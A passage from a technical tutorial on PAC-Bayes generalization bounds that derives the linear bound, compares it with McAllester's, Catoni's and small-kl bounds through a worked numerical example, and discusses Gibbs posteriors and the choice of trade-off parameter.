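This is the only step that uses the allowed failure probability δ, and it does not involve Q, since Z(S) depends only on the sample, the prior and γ. The remaining two steps hold for every Q on any sample with Z(S) ≤ 1/δ, so on those samples the bound holds for all posteriors simultaneously.

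**Step 5: change of measure.** Apply the change-of-measure inequality with f(h) = n·D_γ(L_S(h), L(h)). D_γ always lies between γ and −γ, so the P-average of exp(f) is finite, as the inequality requires. For every Q,

Q-average of n·D_γ(L_S(h), L(h)) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln Z(S) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ).

Let c = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n, which is 0.023 in the running example. Dividing by n shows that the Q-average of D_γ is at most c.

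**Step 6: from D_γ to the linear form.** D_γ(q, p) is a straight line in q. It is convex in p, because minus the logarithm of a linear function is convex. By Jensen's inequality, its value at the averages L_S(Q) and L(Q) is at most its average value over Q, so

D_γ(L_S(Q), L(Q)) ≤ c.

Writing out D_γ and solving for L(Q) gives

L(Q) ≤ ( 1 − exp(γ·L_S(Q) − c) ) / ( 1 − exp(γ) ).

Two elementary estimates simplify the fraction. Since exp(x) ≥ 1 + x for every x, the numerator is at most c − γ·L_S(Q). Since exp(γ) ≤ 1 + γ + γ²/2 for negative γ, the denominator is at least −γ(1 + γ/2), which is positive because γ is above −2. Substituting γ = −2(1 − β) turns −γ into 2(1 − β) and 1 + γ/2 into β, so

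L(Q) ≤ ( 2(1 − β)·L_S(Q) + c ) / ( 2β(1 − β) ) = L_S(Q)/β + c/(2β(1 − β)).

This is the theorem. In McAllester's tutorial, the statement of the lemma for this last step swaps the two error rates, but its proof has them the right way round.

### Where the proof gives something away

The two estimates in step 6 can loosen the bound considerably. In the running example with β = 1/2, the fraction before the estimates equals 0.111, and the linear form gives 0.146. Most of the increase comes from the denominator, where 0.5 replaces 0.632. With β = 0.9, γ is closer to zero and the estimates are accurate, so the bound rises only from 0.179 to 0.183.

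Catoni proved that the fraction is itself a bound, and Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, count it as one of the two tightest known for losses between 0 and 1. It is therefore the better choice when only the number matters. The linear form is easier to analyse because the average of a sum over samples is the sum of the averages, and Dziugaite and colleagues choose it for this reason.

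Step 1 could have used Hoeffding's lemma instead of the straight line. Alquier proves a bound that way, with the other steps almost unchanged. For a fixed λ > 0 (a different parameter from McAllester's), with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

L(Q) ≤ L_S(Q) + λ/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

This version doesn't enlarge the training error, but, like Hoeffding's inequality, it is loose when errors are rare. In the running example, the best λ is about 429 and gives a bound of 0.157, slightly worse than the linear bound at β = 1/2. The difference is much larger when the training error is zero, where this version gives 0.107 and the linear bound gives 0.046.

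Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give the general theorem, in which any convex function of the two error rates can replace D_γ in steps 2 to 5. Only the number on the right of step 1 changes. The most common choice is the small kl, and McAllester shows that kl(q‖p) is the largest value of D_γ(q, p) over all γ. Taking the largest value before averaging can push the average above 1, but for the small kl the average never exceeds 2√n. The resulting bound therefore has ln(2√n/δ) in place of ln(1/δ).

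If the small kl between L_S(Q) and L(Q) is below some number, then so is D_γ for every γ, and step 6 yields the linear bound for all β at once. Thiemann and colleagues prove that bound differently. Compared with fixing β in advance, the bound for all β has an extra ln(2√n), which raises the limit at β = 1/2 from 0.146 to 0.154.

With the plain ln(1/δ), each β has its own Z(S) and so its own set of samples on which the bound may fail. A user who computes the bound at β = 1/2 and at β = 0.9 and reports the smaller value needs both bounds to hold. Giving each a failure probability of δ/2 adds ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, to the ln(1/δ) term. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues identify two published extensions of PAC-Bayes bounds to unbounded losses whose proofs mistakenly omit such a correction when the parameter is chosen after seeing the data.

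### The running example

With n = 1,000, δ = 0.05, a training error of 0.05 and a divergence of 20 nats, ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so the divergence and ln(1/δ) add up to 23.0 nats. With β = 1/2, the first term is 0.05/0.5 = 0.100 and the second is 23.0/500 = 0.046, so the bound on the true error is 0.146. With β = 0.9, the first term falls to 0.0556, but the second rises to 23.0/180 = 0.1278, and the bound is 0.183.

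Counting in mistakes gives the same results. The Gibbs classifier averages 50 mistakes on the training sample. At β = 1/2, each of the 23 nats counts as one mistake, so the total is 50 + 23 = 73, and 73/500 = 0.146. At β = 0.9, each nat counts as five mistakes, so the total is 50 + 115 = 165, and 165/900 = 0.183.

The table changes one quantity at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the running example | Limit at β = 1/2 | Limit at β = 0.9 |
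|---|---|---|
| None | 0.146 | 0.183 |
| n doubles to 2,000 | 0.123 | 0.119 |
| KL divergence doubles to 40 | 0.186 | 0.294 |
| KL divergence is zero (Q = P) | 0.106 | 0.072 |
| Training error is zero | 0.046 | 0.128 |
| Training error doubles to 0.10 | 0.246 | 0.239 |
| δ falls to 0.001 | 0.154 | 0.205 |

Doubling n halves the second term and leaves the first unchanged. This helps more at β = 0.9, where the second term is larger, and above about 1,840 examples the bound is lower at β = 0.9 than at β = 1/2. At a fixed β, the bound never falls below L_S(Q)/β, which is 0.100 at β = 1/2, so β should be close to 1 when the sample is very large.

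The row for n = 2,000 assumes that the divergence stays at 20 nats, but a learner with more data usually narrows the posterior. With Alquier's Gaussian posterior, whose standard deviation is σ/√n, doubling the sample adds about 0.35 nats per parameter to the divergence. For ten parameters that is 3.5 nats, which raises the bound at β = 1/2 from 0.123 to 0.126.

Doubling the divergence from 20 to 40 nats raises the bound by 0.040 at β = 1/2 and by 0.111 at β = 0.9. If the training error stays at 0.05, the bound reaches 1 when the divergence is about 447 nats at β = 1/2 and about 167 nats at β = 0.9. Beyond that point the bound is vacuous, since every error rate satisfies it.

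When the training error is zero, only the second term remains, and the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the 1/√n rate of Hoeffding's inequality. The linear bound is also tighter than Hoeffding's inequality when errors are rare but not absent. The row with Q = P applies to a rule the user fixed in advance, since the prior can be concentrated on that rule. At β = 0.9 its limit is 0.072, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.089 and the exact binomial tail gives 0.063.

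Higher confidence raises the limit only slightly. Lowering the allowed failure probability from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000 adds 3.9 nats, which raises the limit at β = 1/2 by 0.008.

### Trading training error against divergence

A learner can choose Q after seeing the data, for example when training a linear classifier. Such a classifier has a weight vector and predicts one of two labels from the sign of the weighted sum of an example's features. McAllester takes P to be a Gaussian centred at zero with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and Q to be the same Gaussian centred at a learned vector Θ. The KL divergence of Q from P is then ‖Θ‖²/2.

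The training error also has an exact formula. A rule drawn from Q mislabels an example with the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the product of Θ's length and the example's normalised margin. This margin is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between Θ and the example's feature vector, with a minus sign if Θ mislabels the example. Both terms of the bound can therefore be computed without simulation.

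Suppose every training example has a normalised margin of 0.26. If Θ has length 6.3, the divergence is 20 nats and the Gibbs classifier has a training error of 0.05, as in the running example. The rule at the centre of Q makes no training mistakes, so all the errors come from the random draws around it.

The learner can now stretch Θ without changing its direction. At length 8.5 the divergence rises to 36 nats, but the draws stay closer to the direction of Θ and the training error falls to 0.014. At β = 1/2 the limit drops from 0.146 to 0.105. At length 12.6 the training error is almost zero, but the divergence is 80 nats and the limit rises to 0.167. The learner may try all these lengths on the same 1,000 examples and report 0.105, because the theorem holds for every Q on the same event. Trying several values of β would have raised the limit with each value tried.

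McAllester derives a similar bound for dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen weights to zero. If both P and Q drop each weight with probability α, the divergence becomes (1 − α)‖Θ‖²/2. A dropout rate of one half would therefore reduce a divergence of 20 nats to 10. At β = 1/2, this reduction lowers the bound as much as ten fewer training mistakes would, whatever the sample size. Dropout therefore improves the bound only if it adds fewer than ten training mistakes.

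### One drawn rule

Like any bound on L(Q), the theorem gives no guarantee for a particular rule drawn from Q, but a small change to the proof supplies one. Let the learning algorithm turn S into a posterior Q, and draw a single rule h from it. Step 3 still bounds the P-average of exp(n·D_γ). Multiplying by P(h)/Q(h) turns an average over P into an average over Q, so the mean of exp(n·D_γ)·P(h)/Q(h), over both the sample and the draw, is at most 1. Markov's inequality and the two estimates in step 6 then give, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw together,

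L(h) ≤ L_S(h)/β + ( ln(Q(h)/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / (2β(1 − β)n).

Such results are called disintegrated bounds. This inequality is a special case of a general theorem by Rivasplata and co-authors, which *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* restates. Alquier gives the version based on Hoeffding's lemma.

The limit now uses the training error of the drawn rule h, so a draw with many training mistakes has a higher limit, other things equal. The log ratio ln(Q(h)/P(h)) replaces its average, the KL divergence, and varies from draw to draw. For two Gaussians of equal width with a divergence of 20 nats, the log ratio has mean 20 and standard deviation 6.3, so about 95% of draws fall between 7.6 and 32.4 nats. For a rule with training error 0.05 and β = 1/2, the limit ranges from 0.121 to 0.171 over that interval.

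The failure probability δ now covers the draw of one rule as well as the draw of the sample. A user who draws ten rules and keeps the one with the lowest bound has to add ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the complexity term.

Neither bound covers a rule that the user picks from Q without drawing it at random, such as the one at the centre. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, bound the risk of such a rule with the conditional theorem described earlier, but their general version requires the user to fix the rule before seeing S, so it can't be used for a rule learned from S. For majority votes, they avoid this problem by finding lower limits that hold with certainty on the two conditional Gibbs errors. The resulting bounds are up to twice as tight as those of earlier methods, though accuracy is sometimes lower. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*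 (2026) bounds the risk of the rule at the mean of Q by adding a penalty term to the Gibbs bound.

### Losses without an upper limit

The theorem also does not apply to unbounded losses. Common examples are the squared error of a numerical prediction and cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gave to the correct label. The proof fails at step 1, because the curve exp(γx) lies above the straight line for x above 1.

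The problem is not only one of technique, because no formula that uses only the observed losses can detect a large loss missing from the sample. Suppose a rule has a loss of one million on one example in a million and zero loss on the rest. Its expected loss is 1. A sample of 1,000 examples misses the high-loss case 99.9% of the time, and the training loss is then zero. If the user had fixed this rule in advance, the formula at β = 1/2 would put its expected loss below 0.006.

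If the loss has a known maximum L_max, dividing by L_max scales it to between 0 and 1. Multiplying the resulting bound by L_max then gives a bound on the original loss, with the same first term and a second term L_max times as large. In the running example with β = 1/2, a maximum loss of 5 would raise the second term from 0.046 to 0.23. For unbounded losses, McAllester suggests capping the loss at a chosen threshold, though the bound then covers only the capped loss. McAllester also sees capping as useful in training, since algorithms that minimise an unbounded loss tend to be influenced too much by a few extreme examples.

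Other theorems keep the original loss and assume something about its tails. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove a bound that requires only a limit on the mean of the squared loss. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* uses a result by Alquier and co-authors and assumes that each rule's loss is bounded over the possible inputs, by a maximum that may differ between rules. Both bounds rely on assumptions about the losses that the user cannot confirm from the sample.

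## From McAllester's and Catoni's theorems to the linear form

The linear bound follows in a few lines from either of two older results. John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved the small kl bound around 2001, and in 2007 Olivier Catoni published a bound that is nonlinear in the training error. The two derivations give the same formula, apart from a logarithmic term, and show where the linear bound loses accuracy.

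### McAllester's square-root bound

Bayesian methods let a learner put knowledge about a problem into a prior, but their usual justification assumes that the prior describes the problem correctly. Vapnik–Chervonenkis-type bounds hold for every distribution D but do not use such knowledge. Guedj (2019), in *A Primer on PAC-Bayesian Learning*, traces McAllester's theorems back to remarks in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator*, which John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published in 1997.

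McAllester (1998), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, wanted algorithms to benefit from an informative prior while keeping a guarantee that holds whenever the examples are independent draws from one distribution. McAllester (1999), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*, followed a year later with a bound for general sets of rules. In Alquier's statement of it, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

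L(Q) ≤ L_S(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + (5/2)·ln n + 8) / (2n − 1) ).

The formula has no trade-off parameter to tune. In the running example the numerator is 20 + 3.0 + 17.3 + 8 = 48.3, the gap is 0.155, and the upper bound on the true error is 0.205. The terms (5/2)·ln n and 8 add 25.3 to the numerator, more than the 20 from the KL divergence. Much of the later work on these bounds went into shrinking those two terms.

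### The small kl bound

Langford and Seeger replaced the difference between the two error rates with the small kl. Seeger applied the result in 2002 to Gaussian process classifiers, which model the labels with a random function, and found the bounds tight enough to be useful on real tasks with moderate sample sizes. In its current form, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

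kl( L_S(Q) ‖ L(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The limit on the true error is the largest p for which kl(L_S(Q)‖p) is at most the right-hand side. This p has no closed formula, but bisection finds it quickly. In the running example the right-hand side is 27.1/1,000 and the limit is 0.117.

As in the previous section, 2√n is an upper bound on the average of exp(n·kl(L_S(h)‖L(h))) over samples, for one fixed rule h. Laviolette and Marchand give the theorem in its earlier form, with n + 1 in place of 2√n. Their proof uses the reciprocal of the probability that h makes exactly the observed number of mistakes. This reciprocal is at least exp(n·kl). Its average over samples is n + 1, because each of the n + 1 possible numbers of mistakes contributes its probability times the reciprocal of that probability, which is 1.

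*A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2004) halved the logarithmic dependence on the sample size and covered all losses between 0 and 1. *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Linear Classifiers* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2009) gives the exact average for the zero-one loss as a sum. When n = 1,000, this sum is about 40, compared with 63 for Maurer's 2√n and 1,001 for the older n + 1. These differences matter little after taking the logarithm. In the running example, the older form gives 0.121 and Maurer's gives 0.117, which the exact sum lowers by less than 0.001.

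Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)², turns the small kl bound into a square-root bound like McAllester's, with better constants:

L(Q) ≤ L_S(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

In the running example this gives 0.166, compared with 0.205 from the 1999 version. Pinsker's inequality is tight when the error rates are near one half and loose when they are small. For a training error of 0.05 and a true error of 0.10, the small kl is 0.0167, but Pinsker's lower bound on it is only 0.005.

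### Catoni's additive bound

Catoni, a probabilist in Paris, approached the problem with tools from statistical mechanics. In that vocabulary the training error of a rule plays the part of an energy, and the parameter λ is an inverse temperature. A high λ concentrates the Gibbs posterior on the rules with the fewest training mistakes. The previous section gave a bound based on Hoeffding's lemma, which Alquier attributes essentially to a preprint that Catoni wrote in 2003. Its right-hand side is

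L_S(Q) + λ/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

This additive bound is also linear in the training error and the KL divergence, so it is easy to confuse with the linear PAC-Bayes bound. The constant λ/(8n) remains even when the Gibbs classifier makes no training mistakes. At the best λ, the two terms after L_S(Q) add up to √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)), which gives a square-root bound without the logarithm of n.

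When the two bounds weight the KL divergence against the training error in the same proportion, which means λ = 2(1 − β)n, the linear bound is lower exactly when its value is below 1/4. If x denotes L_S(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ, the additive bound is x + (1 − β)/4 and the linear bound is x/β. The linear bound equals x + (1 − β)(x/β), so it is lower than the additive bound exactly when x/β < 1/4.

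The largest possible variance of a loss between 0 and 1 is 1/4. Hoeffding's lemma uses this maximum whatever the error rate, so the additive bound, unlike the linear one, does not get tighter when errors are rare and the variance is smaller.

### From Catoni's curve to a straight line

Catoni's later work dropped approximations of this kind. *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* mentions that earlier versions of the study used a Bernstein bound, a variance-based approximation. Keeping the exact exponential average for a coin toss was simpler and gave a tighter bound. For one fixed rule with 200 mistakes on 1,000 examples, the exact calculation bounds the true error rate by 0.2402 at 99% confidence, compared with 0.248 from Hoeffding's inequality.

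For Gibbs classifiers the result is the fraction that appeared in step 6 of the proof of the linear bound. Let C be a positive number fixed before the data arrive, and let

x = L_S(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (Cn).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q then satisfies

L(Q) ≤ (1 − exp(−Cx)) / (1 − exp(−C)).

As a function of x, the right-hand side is a curve that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and bends downwards, so it lies below its tangent at zero. Replacing the curve with this tangent gives

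L(Q) ≤ x · C/(1 − exp(−C)).

Catoni states this straight-line version in the same theorem as the curve. A remark a few pages earlier in the monograph supplies the last step. The slope C/(1 − exp(−C)) is at most 1/(1 − C/2) when C is below 2. Putting β = 1 − C/2 turns the bound into x/β, and since C = 2(1 − β), this equals

L_S(Q)/β + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2β(1 − β)n).

This is the linear PAC-Bayes bound. Everything needed to derive it had therefore been published by 2007, though Catoni did not write the formula in this form.

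In the running example with C = 1, which corresponds to β = 1/2, the tangent gives 0.115, only 0.004 above the curve. The rest of the rise to the linear bound's 0.146 comes from rounding the slope up from 1.58 to 2, not from linearity, and the only advantage of rounding is simpler algebra. Catoni's tangent is linear in the same two quantities and never higher than the linear bound. At C = 1 it is also below the small kl bound, which is 0.117.

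Catoni reports in his monograph that some critics thought the PAC-Bayes approach could offer essentially nothing beyond elementary union bounds. He agrees when the prior is on a discrete set of rules and the posterior picks a single rule, but argues that his more refined bounds, which adapt the prior to the problem, would be hard to obtain from union bounds.

### McAllester's statement and the name

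McAllester's tutorial of 2013 put the bound into the form that later authors took up. With a parameter λ above 1/2, the right-hand side is

( L_S(Q) + (λ/n)·(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) ) / (1 − 1/(2λ)).

McAllester presents the result as the PAC-Bayes counterpart of an Occam bound that has the same form but with ln(1/P(h)) in place of the KL divergence. The Occam bound holds for all λ at once, without being loosened, because its proof defines for each rule a single event on which the guarantee may fail and introduces λ only afterwards. The PAC-Bayes proof does not give this, because λ is already inside the exponential average that the proof controls.

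Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues called this form the linear PAC-Bayes bound in 2020. They used it to compare priors, where its simplicity matters more than its constants.

### From the small kl bound to the same line

The second derivation starts from the small kl bound and needs two inequalities. The first is a version of Pinsker's inequality for small error rates. Whenever q is below p,

kl(q‖p) ≥ (p − q)² / (2p).

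For fixed p, kl(x‖p) and its first derivative in x are both zero at x = p, and its second derivative is 1/(x(1 − x)). When q < p, the second derivative is at least 1/p between q and p, so integrating twice from p down to q proves that kl(q‖p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p). The ordinary Pinsker inequality follows in the same way because 1/(x(1 − x)) is at least 4. For q = 0.05 and p = 0.10, the refined inequality gives a lower bound of 0.0125 and Pinsker's gives 0.005, while the true value is 0.0167.

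Let c = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n, the right-hand side of the small kl bound. If L(Q) is above L_S(Q), the refined inequality gives

L(Q) − L_S(Q) ≤ √( 2c·L(Q) ).

If L(Q) is not above L_S(Q), this holds trivially. Thiemann and colleagues trace this inequality to a 2003 paper by McAllester. It still has the unknown L(Q) on both sides. The second inequality, which Keshet and co-authors applied at this point in 2011, removes the square root. For positive x, y and λ,

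√(xy) ≤ (λx + y/λ) / 2,

because the square of √(λx) − √(y/λ) cannot be negative. With x = L(Q) and y = 2c, the gap L(Q) − L_S(Q) is at most λL(Q)/2 + c/λ. Collecting the terms in L(Q) on the left and dividing by 1 − λ/2, which is positive when λ is below 2, gives the bound of Thiemann and colleagues:

L(Q) ≤ L_S(Q)/(1 − λ/2) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (λ(1 − λ/2)n).

With β = 1 − λ/2, this is the linear bound with ln(2√n/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). The small kl bound does not contain λ, and the two inequalities after it use only algebra, so the user may choose λ after seeing the data. In the running example, the best value is λ = 0.63, or β = 0.68, which gives a limit of 0.136.

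The step that introduces λ loses nothing at the best λ. Solving the inequality with the square root directly, as a quadratic in √L(Q), gives

L(Q) ≤ L_S(Q) + c + √( c² + 2c·L_S(Q) ),

which is also 0.136. The whole increase from the small kl bound's 0.117 therefore comes from the refined Pinsker inequality. Splitting the square root into two gives a simpler formula, L_S(Q) + √(2c·L_S(Q)) + 2c, which Alquier credits to Tolstikhin and Seldin. It is looser, at 0.156, but it shows that the gap shrinks like 1/n when the training error is zero and like 1/√n otherwise.

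The extra ln(2√n), or 4.1 nats, in the bound of Thiemann and colleagues helps only if the user has no good guess for β. The bound with plain ln(1/δ) gives 0.126 at its best value, β = 0.70, and is below their 0.136 if the user fixes β in advance between about 0.56 and 0.81. Outside that range, the bound of Thiemann and colleagues is lower.

### One parameter under several names

Most of these works use λ for the trade-off parameter, but its definition varies. The table converts each convention to β. The last two columns give the parameter's value at two settings of β, with n = 1,000 where that value depends on n.

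| Work | Symbol and range | Relation to β | At β = 1/2 | At β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and co-authors | β between 0 and 1 | β | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| McAllester, 2013 | λ above 1/2 | β = 1 − 1/(2λ) | 1 | 5 |
| Thiemann and colleagues | λ between 0 and 2 | β = 1 − λ/2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Germain and colleagues | C above 0 | β = 1 − C/2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Catoni, 2007 | λ above 0 | β = 1 − λ/(2n) | 1,000 | 200 |

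The relation in the last two rows gives a linear bound only when C is below 2, that is, when Catoni's λ is below 2n. Catoni's curved bound also holds for larger values. The additive bound has no exact equivalent in β, but its λ is on the same scale as Catoni's, since the same posterior minimises both bounds at any given λ.

McAllester's λ is the reciprocal of the λ of Thiemann and colleagues, so the two agree only at 1. Confusing them at other values can change the bound considerably. In the running example, λ = 0.6 in the notation of Thiemann and colleagues gives β = 0.7 and a linear bound of 0.126. In McAllester's notation, λ = 0.6 gives β = 1/6 and a bound of 0.383.

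### The forms compared

The next table applies each bound to the running example and to two variants with different training errors. All three columns have n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and a divergence of 20 nats. The additive bound is shown at its best λ, which a user would have had to guess before seeing the data. The bound of Thiemann and colleagues is also shown at its best λ, which can be chosen after seeing the data.

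| Bound | Training error 0 | Training error 0.05 | Training error 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAllester's square root, 1999 | 0.155 | 0.205 | 0.455 |
| Square root from the small kl | 0.116 | 0.166 | 0.416 |
| Additive, λ = 429 | 0.107 | 0.157 | 0.407 |
| Linear, β = 1/2 | 0.046 | 0.146 | 0.646 |
| Thiemann and colleagues | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.458 |
| Small kl | 0.027 | 0.117 | 0.413 |
| Catoni's curve, β = 1/2 | 0.036 | 0.111 | 0.437 |

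The ranking of the bounds depends on the training error. With no training mistakes, the bounds that use the small variance of rare errors are much tighter than the square-root and additive bounds. At a training error of 0.30, the linear bound at β = 1/2 is the loosest in the table because it doubles the training error, and the additive bound is the tightest. The small kl bound is close to the tightest in every column, although it has no parameter to tune.

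Because the small kl is the largest value of D_γ over all γ, the small kl bound amounts to Catoni's bound for all C at once, with the extra term ln(2√n). Germain and colleagues point out that the small kl bound would never be above Catoni's without that term, but that because of it, Catoni's bound is always lower for some values of C. In the running example, these values run from about 0.54 to 1.37, a range wide enough that choosing a C within it doesn't take much luck.

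### Why a looser form is still in use

Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues chose the linear bound because its average over samples depends only on the average training error and the average KL divergence. For the same learning algorithm, the prior with the smaller average divergence therefore gives the lower average bound. The average of the small kl bound also depends on how the training error and the divergence vary together across samples. Catoni's tangent would serve the same purpose as the linear bound, with a smaller slope.

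The linear form is also easy to minimise. At a fixed β, minimising it over Q means minimising 2(1 − β)n·L_S(Q) + KL(Q‖P), a weighted sum with an exact minimiser. The small kl bound is harder to minimise because, as Germain and colleagues point out, it is not an explicit function of L_S(Q) and KL(Q‖P). Thiemann and colleagues add that it is not convex in Q, and they devised their own bound to avoid this problem.

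Catoni's curve is an increasing function of the same weighted sum as the linear bound, so the same Q minimises both. The linear bound follows from the curve by algebra alone, on the same samples and with the same δ. A learner can therefore minimise the linear form, because it is easy to minimise, and then report the curve's value at the same β with the same confidence.

The advantage in minimisation can also disappear when the learner restricts Q to a convenient family. Germain and colleagues trained linear classifiers with Gaussian distributions, using gradient descent on both objectives. The small kl objective tended to have a single local minimum, so they ran the search once. Catoni's objective could have several, particularly for large C, so they used 10 random starting points for C up to 10 and 100 for larger C.

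In these experiments, one algorithm minimised the tighter small kl bound on all the training data. Another minimised Catoni's weighted sum and chose C by cross-validation, repeatedly training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the rest. Its classifiers were competitive with support vector machines and with AdaBoost, a standard method for combining simple rules, while those from the first algorithm generally had higher error rates. So the bound that gives the best available guarantee for a given Q can be a poor one to minimise when choosing Q.

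### How tight a bound of this kind can be

All the modern forms in the comparison come from the previous section's general theorem, which Germain and colleagues proved in 2009. Take any convex function Δ(q, p) of a training error q and a true error p. For the zero-one loss, let I be the largest value, over all p, of the average of exp(n·Δ(q, p)) when q is the share of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

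Δ( L_S(Q), L(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(I/δ) ) / n.

Choosing Δ = 2(q − p)² gives the square-root bound, and Δ = kl(q‖p) gives the small kl bound. Choosing the function D_γ from the previous section, for which I = 1, gives Catoni's curve. The linear bound comes from Δ = 2(1 − β)(βp − q), again with I = 1. This raises the question of whether another Δ would do better than all of them.

A short argument limits what any Δ can achieve. Fix the observed training error q and a candidate p for the true error. Because Δ is convex, its graph as a function of the training error lies on or above a straight line that touches it at q. Let s be the slope of that line. Replacing Δ by the line can only lower the average of exp(n·Δ), and for the line the average has an exact value, exp(n·(Δ(q, p) − D_s(q, p))). Here D_s is Catoni's function with s in place of γ, and it is never larger than kl(q‖p). So I is at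 least exp(n·(Δ(q, p) − kl(q‖p))), which rearranges to

Δ(q, p) ≤ kl(q‖p) + (ln I)/n.

If kl(q‖p) is at most (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n, then Δ(q, p) is at most (KL(Q‖P) + ln(I/δ))/n, and the theorem does not rule out p. So no choice of Δ can exclude a true error that the small kl bound would allow with ln(1/δ) in place of ln(2√n/δ).

In the running example this floor is 0.1107. Catoni's bound reaches it at C = 0.86 and is 0.1114 at C = 1, while the small kl bound, which doesn't require guessing C, is 0.1173. A better Δ therefore can't improve Catoni's bound with a well-guessed C, and it can lower the small kl bound by at most 0.007.

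In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes Be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021), Foong and co-authors found that for a fixed algorithm and data set, the tightest bound from the theorem coincides with Catoni's. They also proved a lower limit on the average bound when the data set varies. According to Alquier's summary of these results, no Δ seems to give a smaller bound on average than the small kl, up to the term ln(2√n). Hellström and Guedj extended the analysis to other kinds of loss in *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds*. They showed that the best Δ is the Cramér function, which measures how fast the probability of a misleading average shrinks as the sample grows. For losses between 0 and 1, this function is the small kl.

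The floor applies only to bounds that compare two averages through a convex function and measure complexity by the KL divergence. Even for a single rule fixed in advance, where the divergence is zero, the best alternative, the exact binomial tail bound, is tighter. With 50 mistakes on 1,000 examples, it gives 0.063, while the floor is 0.069. Foong and co-authors similarly found that, in small artificial classification tasks, the sharpest bounds based on held-out data gave better guarantees than the PAC-Bayes bounds they tried.

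In 2023, Jang, Jun and co-authors replaced the fixed function Δ with the winnings of a gambler who bets on each successive loss. They recovered the small kl bound by loosening the resulting bound, which has no closed formula and must be evaluated numerically.

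## Choosing the trade-off parameter and the posterior that minimises the bound

The linear bound holds for every posterior Q at once, so a learner can search for the Q that minimises it. For a fixed β, the exact minimiser is the Gibbs posterior. Choosing β is harder because the theorem requires it to be fixed before the data are seen.

### The best posterior at a fixed β

Let c = 2(1 − β). The right-hand side of the linear bound then equals

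( c·n·L_S(Q) + KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / (2β(1 − β)n),

and only the first two terms of the numerator depend on Q. Applying the change-of-measure inequality to f(h) = −c·n·L_S(h) gives, for every Q,

c·n·L_S(Q) + KL(Q‖P) ≥ −ln Z,

where Z is the P-average of exp(−c·n·L_S(h)). Equality holds for exactly one distribution, the Gibbs posterior:

Q(h) = P(h)·exp(−2(1 − β)·n·L_S(h)) / Z.

This Q therefore minimises the bound, and the minimum is (−ln Z + ln(1/δ)) / (2β(1 − β)n). For the zero-one loss, n·L_S(h) is the number of training mistakes h makes, so each extra mistake multiplies the weight of h by exp(−c).

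For example, suppose three rules have training errors of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.20 on n = 100 examples, with a uniform prior and δ = 0.05.

| | β = 1/2 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor for each extra training mistake | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Weight of the rule with 5 mistakes | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Weight of the rule with 6 mistakes | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Weight of the rule with 20 mistakes | 0.0000002 | 0.03 |
| Training error of Q | 0.053 | 0.058 |
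| KL(Q‖P) in nats | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Linear bound | 0.176 | 0.248 |

At β = 1/2, putting all the weight on the best rule would give a limit of 0.182, and leaving Q equal to the prior would give 0.267. The Gibbs posterior gives a lower limit than both because the second rule is almost as good as the first, and including it raises the training-error term by less than it reduces the divergence term.

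When the rules have many real-valued parameters, Z is an integral that nobody can compute exactly, so a learner usually settles for a Gaussian Q. Any Q other than the Gibbs posterior G raises the bound by KL(Q‖G)/(2β(1 − β)n), which is 0.002 per nat at β = 1/2 and n = 1,000. The best Gaussian is therefore the one with the smallest divergence from G. Alquier points out that this Gaussian is a special case of what statisticians call a variational approximation.

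### β as a temperature

A physical system at temperature T is in a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T). In Catoni's analogy, the Gibbs posterior therefore has inverse temperature c·n, or 2(1 − β)n. As β approaches 1, the temperature rises without limit and Q approaches the prior. As β approaches 0, the temperature falls towards 1/(2n), the lowest that the linear bound covers.

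More data also concentrates the posterior. If the three rules kept the same error rates on 1,000 examples, the second would make ten more mistakes than the first. At β = 1/2 its weight would be smaller by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, and Q would be almost a point mass.

A bad choice of the trade-off parameter does more harm to a Gibbs posterior than to a rule that minimises the training error. As Alquier explains, the parameter affects the Gibbs posterior's predictions, but for the rule that minimises the training error it enters only the guarantee. If a loose bound leads to the wrong value, the resulting Gibbs classifier is likely to perform badly.

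### The best β for a given posterior

Now fix Q and vary β. With K = KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ), the minimum over β lies at

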